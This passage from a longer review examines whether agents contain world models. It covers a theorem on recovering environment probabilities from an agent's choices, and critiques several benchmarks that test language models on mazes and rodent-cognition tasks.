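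A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, then for any goal up to depth *n*, the agent is at least 80% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent.

### Either-or goals

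The proof works by offering the agent a choice and observing which option it takes. Suppose a robot knows that a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer wants to find out this figure from the robot. The observer asks it to push the door ten times, returning to the same spot after each push, and to achieve one of two results: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. The robot must commit to one result with its first move, for example by turning left for the first and right for the second.

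The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it should choose the more likely result. With *r* = 6, the door has a 35% chance of opening at most six times and a 65% chance of opening more often, so the robot turns right. With *r* = 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it turns left.

The observer asks about every value of *r* from 0 to 10 and finds that the robot switches at 7. If the robot always chooses correctly, the door must open on about 65% to 74% of pushes. The observer can work this out from the robot's first moves, without seeing anyone push the door. Asking about more pushes would narrow the range, and asking similar questions about every other action would reveal the rest of the model.

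### The error bound

A robot that sometimes fails may switch at the wrong value of *r*, which makes the estimate less accurate. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, *P* is 0.7. If the robot can handle goals of depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most √(0.42/80), or about 0.07, so the estimate will be between 0.63 and 0.77. Halving this bound would require goals about four times as deep.

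The bound is less useful for rare events. If the door opened on one push in 1,000, the same robot's error could be as large as 0.005, five times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without representing that a rare event is possible.

### Why one-step goals are not enough

At a depth of 1, the bound is meaningless because *n* − 1 is zero. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no method can recover the probabilities from an agent whose goals all concern the next state.

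Suppose pushing opens the door 70% of the time and pulling opens it 20% of the time. An agent whose only task is to open the door on its next move needs to know that pushing works better, but not by how much. It would make the same choice if pushing worked 30% or 99% of the time, so we can't infer the figure from its choice. Such an agent may still have a model, but it can succeed without one.

### Containing a model and using a plan

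The theorem shows that an observer could recover a model from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to make those choices. A lookup table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem. The conference version is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" describes the result better than "need".

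A complete table would be impossibly large in practice. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. But the original proof uses only a small set of simple goals, which a table might be able to cover.

The Sokoban edits show that a particular plan, stored in a known part of one agent's network, guides what that agent does. The theorem doesn't cover this agent, which always has the same goal.

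The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet. If the agent always fails at even one required goal that was achievable, δ is 1 and the theorem gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions, and all of them failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The method may therefore work more widely than the proof guarantees, at least in very small environments that the agent can see in full. The 2026 extension covers agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random, though the model recovered from partly random agents is less accurate.

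Detour tests fall outside the theorem because the theorem assumes that the probabilities never change. An agent could meet all the theorem's conditions in one building and still keep trying to use a door that has since been locked. The successor agent in the five-place maze had a similar weakness. Richens and Everitt had already proved in 2024 that an agent must have a causal model to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment.

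The extraction procedure can also miss a model that exists. If an agent knows its environment well but plans badly, its choices won't reliably reveal what it knows. Richens and colleagues accept that probes might succeed in such cases. The taxi model, which failed many detours despite its detailed street map, is a similar example.

Richens and colleagues argue that intervention tests may be circular, because expecting an agent to respond consistently to an edit assumes that it already has a causal model. This objection seems too strong, because the edits could have failed, and many did on the hard Sokoban levels.

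If an agent follows an edited plan, that shows the plan guides its behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent made its original plan by predicting the effects of its actions. The better evidence for prediction is that the network's weights move a planned box from square to square as a real push would, and that the agent needs more time to think when the corridor is longer.

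## Language-model agents in mazes and animal-cognition tasks

The agents in the earlier sections learned in environments that researchers had chosen. Language models are already trained on vast amounts of text, and their developers rarely disclose what was in it. To test one in a maze, a researcher sends it a description or picture of its surroundings. The model replies with a move, and a program carries it out and returns the result. The model's weights don't change during the test, so it can remember the maze only through text or images that it can still read.

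### Early tests with described rooms and video walkthroughs

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models, including GPT-4, on written versions of experiments that psychologists had run on people using pictures or video. In one version, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds $50. In the shortcut test, a new door in the lobby leads to room 7, which leads straight to room 6. In the detour test, the door from room 4 to room 6 no longer opens, but the lobby now also leads to room 6 through rooms 7 and 8.

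On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 averaged 0.56 on shortcuts like this and 0.55 on detours, compared with 0.99 when the goal was one step away. The study has no human scores for the written questions.

The questions contain every connection, including the new ones, so a correct answer requires only an unlabelled graph. Tolman's rats had no such information about where the 18 new paths went. Even with this help, GPT-4 often failed. On layouts with dense clusters of rooms, it could list the connected rooms, but its routes included connections that didn't exist, ran in loops or were longer than necessary. With the randomness of its answers set to the minimum, it failed all 30 attempts to find the shortest path to a place in the next cluster.

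The wording of the questions may have caused some of the failures on shortcuts. In the published example, the model has to choose the room that leads to the most money, and rooms 2 and 7 both lead to the same $50. Path length isn't part of the question, yet room 2 would presumably count as wrong. When the researchers added a prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 1.00 on this kind of shortcut. The prompt didn't help GPT-4 with shortcuts that used a teleporter, where it scored 0.50 with the prompt and 0.54 without it.

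Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, came closer to the animal experiments with a set of tests called SPACE. They built 30 virtual environments from ten layouts, some based on mazes that Tolman and Banino had used. The model watched a walkthrough from the start to the goal. In the route retracing task, it then had to repeat the route. In the shortcut discovery task, the walkthrough took a roundabout route, and the model had to find a shorter one it hadn't seen.

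GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took these tests with three views of the environment: first-person camera images, an image of a small map of the 2.5 m square around the model, and the same map in text characters. Text-only models received only the text map. The scores are path efficiencies, calculated as for the blind navigation agents.

| View | GPT-4o, retracing | GPT-4o, shortcuts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retracing | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shortcuts |
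|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person images | 6.6% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Local map, image | 23.6% | 25.9% | 15.4% | 13.7% |
| Local map, text | 27.5% | 26.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% |

The 29 human participants took only the multiple-choice tests, so there are no human scores for retracing or shortcuts. After watching a first-person walkthrough, they chose the correct sketch map 96.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for GPT-4o and 25% for guessing.

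An agent that had memorised the route but had no map should retrace the route well and miss the shortcuts. GPT-4o was about equally bad at both, which suggests a more basic problem. In another test, it could see the entire maze from above at every step and only had to reach the exit. It succeeded in 21.5% of mazes drawn in text and 10.4% of those shown as images. Since it usually failed even with the whole maze in view, its failure to find shortcuts is weak evidence that it had no map in memory.

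### Rodent tasks drawn in text

Models released since then have done much better on some similar tasks. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 13 models on nine standard rodent experiments, each turned into a small grid of text characters. The experiments include the water maze, several other mazes, pressing a lever for food, and crossing a box to avoid a shock. All nine use the same instructions, which don't mention the goal, so the model has to work it out from the rewards. In each reply, it can make up to eight moves and write itself a note of up to 500 characters.

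Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, at 86.7%. The best model with public weights scored 68.0%, and random moves scored 38.0%. No rodents took these tests, so Bugaud estimated the rodent reference of 78.9% from published learning curves. These curves often measured something other than the share of trials a trained animal would pass, such as the length of a swim. The 70% estimate for avoiding shocks comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while sedentary rats reached about 53%. Bugaud describes the estimates as order-of-magnitude reference points, so Claude's lead of about eight points is little evidence that it outperforms rodents.

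Bugaud's averaging method also inflates the models' scores. Each model was tested on every task in three views, and only its best view on each task counted. The leading models had just ten trials per task in each view. With so few trials, a model whose true success rate was 80% in all three views would average about 90% on the best of the three. According to Bugaud, using only the default view lowers the models' scores by about 5 to 15 points. That would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, which could be above or below the rodent reference.

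The average probably doesn't measure map-making. The default view shows the whole layout from above on every turn. In a real water maze, the animal must remember where the hidden platform is, but here the platform appears on the grid as a symbol. Bugaud wrote a search program that reads the grid and heads for any visible goal, and it solved every trial of the water maze. Of the other two views, one shows only the area near the agent and the other shows a crude first-person scene, so they could test memory for places. But since Bugaud counts whichever view gave the best result, a high average doesn't show that a model succeeded with either of these.

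The most impressive improvement is in the radial arm maze, where an agent has to collect food from four of eight arms without going back to one it has emptied. The best model with public weights succeeded 10% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time. The task requires keeping track of past choices, but a list of visited arms would be enough. Four of the nine tasks involve little or no route-finding, and in Bugaud's descriptions, none of the nine opens a new path or closes an old one.

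Bugaud also varied the interface for one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It scored 20.0% when it could plan up to 16 moves per reply and 57.0% when it could see only its latest observation and moves. Some of this range is probably noise, because the default settings were run separately for several of these comparisons, with 15 trials per task each time, and scored from 31.1% to 46.7%. Bugaud's conclusion that the results describe a model together with its interface, rather than the model alone, still seems right.

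### Mazes that the model cannot see

*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) tests an agent in a maze whose layout it never sees. It is given only the size of the grid and its starting position, and after each move it receives a sentence, such as a report that a wall is in the way. It has to find a key, use it to open a treasure chest, and leave by the only exit within a limited number of steps.

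Some of the mazes have rivers and pits. A river carries the agent up to two cells downstream without indicating the direction, and a pit sends it to another pit. Because rivers and pits both displace the agent this way, it can't track its position just by adding up its own moves (path integration).

Potapov ran four smaller models on ten mazes of each type, ten times per maze. The table shows the share they solved with the higher step limit.

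| Mazes | Random walk | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Light | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, plain (first set) | 24.3% | 11% | 65% | 79% | 28% |
| 4×4, plain | 9.2% | 4% | 8% | 39% | 17% |
| 4×3, rivers and pits | 20.6% | 10% | 25% | 27% | 9% |
| 5×4, rivers and pits | 3.2% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

None of these models beat a random walk in mazes of 5×4 or larger. Size may not be the only reason, because the 5×4 mazes in the table also had rivers and pits. The better results on small mazes don't show that a model had a map, since an agent can beat a random walk just by not walking into the same wall twice.

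In a few runs on the 5×4 mazes, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%. When Potapov had them write notes before each move, the figures rose to 60% and 70%. He considers the unaided results far below what people can do, but gives no human scores for these mazes.

Even a perfect score would not show whether the agent could handle a change to the maze. Potapov could test this by letting an agent solve a maze, closing a passage it had used, and starting it again from another cell while letting it keep its record of the first trip. An agent that had worked out how the cells connect should need far fewer steps than one new to the maze.

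### Exploring first and getting the task later

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, do change the task after the agent has explored. Their AutumnBench consists of 43 small grid worlds, including arcade-style games and simulations of growing plants. The agent first explores without any reward, for as long as it likes, and can reset the world to its starting state. It then gets one of three tests, which makes 129 problems in all:

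- fill in a hidden part of the final scene in a sequence, by choosing from six options
- play a version of the world in which one rule changes partway through, and identify when it changed
- bring part of the grid into a specified arrangement

The last of these resembles the latent-learning experiments with rats, because the agent gets its goal only after exploring. The test with the changed rule is closer to a detour task, though the agent has to notice the change and may not have to work around it.

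Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better on all three kinds of test and in every world. However, the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, which the researchers chose to represent an engaged participant, so five successes out of 20 on a pass-or-fail problem earn a full score. Each model had only one attempt. The models date from mid-2025, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

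The differences in how people and models explored may be more informative. People reset every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone might to see the effect of changing one action. The models repeated much less. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people used resets to test their ideas about the rules, but acknowledge that they have shown only an association.

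They also report that models often kept following the rules they had inferred while exploring, even after recognising that new observations contradicted them. An agent with this weakness could have an accurate map and still fail a detour test, because it would keep planning routes through a door that is now closed.

### Familiar mazes and invented places

A model may have read about a maze before being tested on it, so it might already know the layout, or recognise the experiment and know what the subject is supposed to do. A rat in a water maze has to discover that there is a platform, whereas a model that has read about water mazes could guess this, especially since CheeseBench's instructions describe the model as an agent "placed in a behavioral experiment".

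Researchers could test whether a model relies on the published version of a famous task by keeping the task's appearance and changing its rule. For example, food in a radial arm maze could reappear in the arm the agent had just emptied. A model relying on the published version would keep going to other arms. Bugaud doesn't report such a test.

Momennejad and colleagues reduced the risk that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training by writing new ones, based on experiments that had never used text. They also referred GPT-4 to a figure in one of the original papers and asked it to describe the experiment and draw the map, but it couldn't. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was reciting answers. The questions have since appeared online, so a newer model may have been trained on them, which would make its score harder to interpret.

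Private problems also help detect memorization, because a model that had learned the public mazes from its training data should do worse on unpublished ones of the same difficulty. Warrier and colleagues keep some of their problems private, and Potapov has a hidden group of mazes with objects and cell types that researchers haven't seen. But all the results he reports come from the easier group he intends for training.

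Invented names can also help separate reasoning about a structure from familiarity with its contents. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 models pairs of facts, such as that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, and asked about relationships the facts implied. The larger models usually answered correctly, and did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names. They therefore weren't relying on the names, though they could still have relied on their knowledge of families.

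Qin and colleagues then edited the models' internal activity. They ran a model on the facts about Alice, Beth and Carol, and separately on matching facts about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. In the first run, they replaced the activity at the first "Beth" with the activity at "Eve" from the second. The model then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. If the copied activity had included the fact that Eve's mother was Daisy, the model should have named Daisy as her mother, so it evidently stores a person's name separately from that person's place in the family.

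They conclude that models store relationships mainly as links between pairs and combine the links when a question requires it, instead of placing everyone in one coordinate system beforehand. This is closer to a graph than a metric map. It might help explain why GPT-4 could list connections between rooms but not join them into a route, although these experiments used different models and only three names at a time.

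A model that learns about places through training may store them differently. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a city with 1,024 places, so no model could have read about it. They trained a small language model on sentences giving the distance and direction between pairs of places. After training on 80% of the pairs, it predicted the distances for the rest with an average error of 0.11%. The city was 100 km across, and a non-linear probe could read a place's coordinates from the model's activity to within about 1.2 km, compared with 39 km for an untrained model.

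This is better evidence of a consistent layout than a model's knowledge of a real city would be. But the model had a lot of information to learn from, since the training data included each place's distance to roughly 800 others. Decoding the coordinates also doesn't show that the model used them.

Xia and colleagues next trained the model on descriptions of shortest routes. When both places had appeared in other routes, the model gave exactly the shortest route for 83.6% of new pairs. It never did this for places that had appeared in no routes, though it generally headed in the right direction. The model coped poorly when the researchers forced it off its path, and its ability to recover depended on the routes it had trained on. The taxi transformers trained on efficient routes had the same weakness.

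### Maps kept in notes or code

An agent that can write notes or run programs may keep its map outside the neural network. It could draw the maze in a file, mark a door as closed and run a search program to find another route. The agent as a whole would then have a map and would rightly pass a detour test, but its success would reveal little about the network. Potapov mentions that agents have largely solved ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with unexplained rules, by writing programs that simulate the games. He doesn't think this is enough for general intelligence.

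The simplest control is to test the same agent with and without notes, as Potapov did. The notes included the agent's position and the chest's location, all of which followed from messages the agent could already see. Because the notes helped, he infers that the models don't work this information out internally when they simply choose a move.

Another explanation is that writing gives a model more computation before each move. Potapov could check this by letting the agent write its notes and deleting them after every move. If it still solved 60% of the mazes, the benefit would come from the extra thinking and not from keeping a written record. Even with notes, the smaller models solved none of the 5×4 mazes, so having somewhere to write is not enough.

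Researchers can also test whether an agent relies on its notes by editing them. Suppose an agent has written that the key is at (1, 2), and a researcher changes this to (2, 0). If the agent goes to (2, 0), it is relying on the note, but if it goes to (1, 2), it must have recovered the location from its earlier messages. Neither Potapov nor Bugaud reports such an edit. Bugaud varied how many past observations the model could see, but didn't test it without its notes.

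### Errors in reading the display

A model can also fail because it misreads its input. To check for this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and an older model simple questions about the displays in their tests. On the local maps drawn in text, GPT-4o answered correctly 90.9% of the time on average. It always gave its own position correctly but listed the open cells correctly only 77.5% of the time. With first-person images, it could name any landmark in view. But when given two consecutive images and asked which of four actions had led from one to the other, it chose correctly only 59.3% of the time.

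Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the models understood the displays but lacked spatial cognition. This is reasonable for the text maps, but not for the first-person walkthroughs, which had at least 61 images. GPT-4o was right about 59.3% of moves, so if its errors were independent, it would get ten in a row right only about 0.5% of the time. It could hardly have reconstructed the route from such an inaccurate record of its turns, even if it was able to make a map.

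A display can also make a task too easy, as in CheeseBench's water maze. Bugaud's search program is a good control for this because it has no memory of earlier trials, so any task it can solve from the current screen doesn't require a remembered map.

Warrier and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions also affected the models' scores, although people stayed well ahead with every version they tried. They recommend reporting results for several versions. In AutumnBench, people watched coloured squares move on a screen, while the models received lists of colour names. In SPACE, people who saw the local maps as images chose the right sketch map every time, but those who saw them as text did so only 66.7% of the time. Some of the human lead in AutumnBench may therefore come from the easier display.
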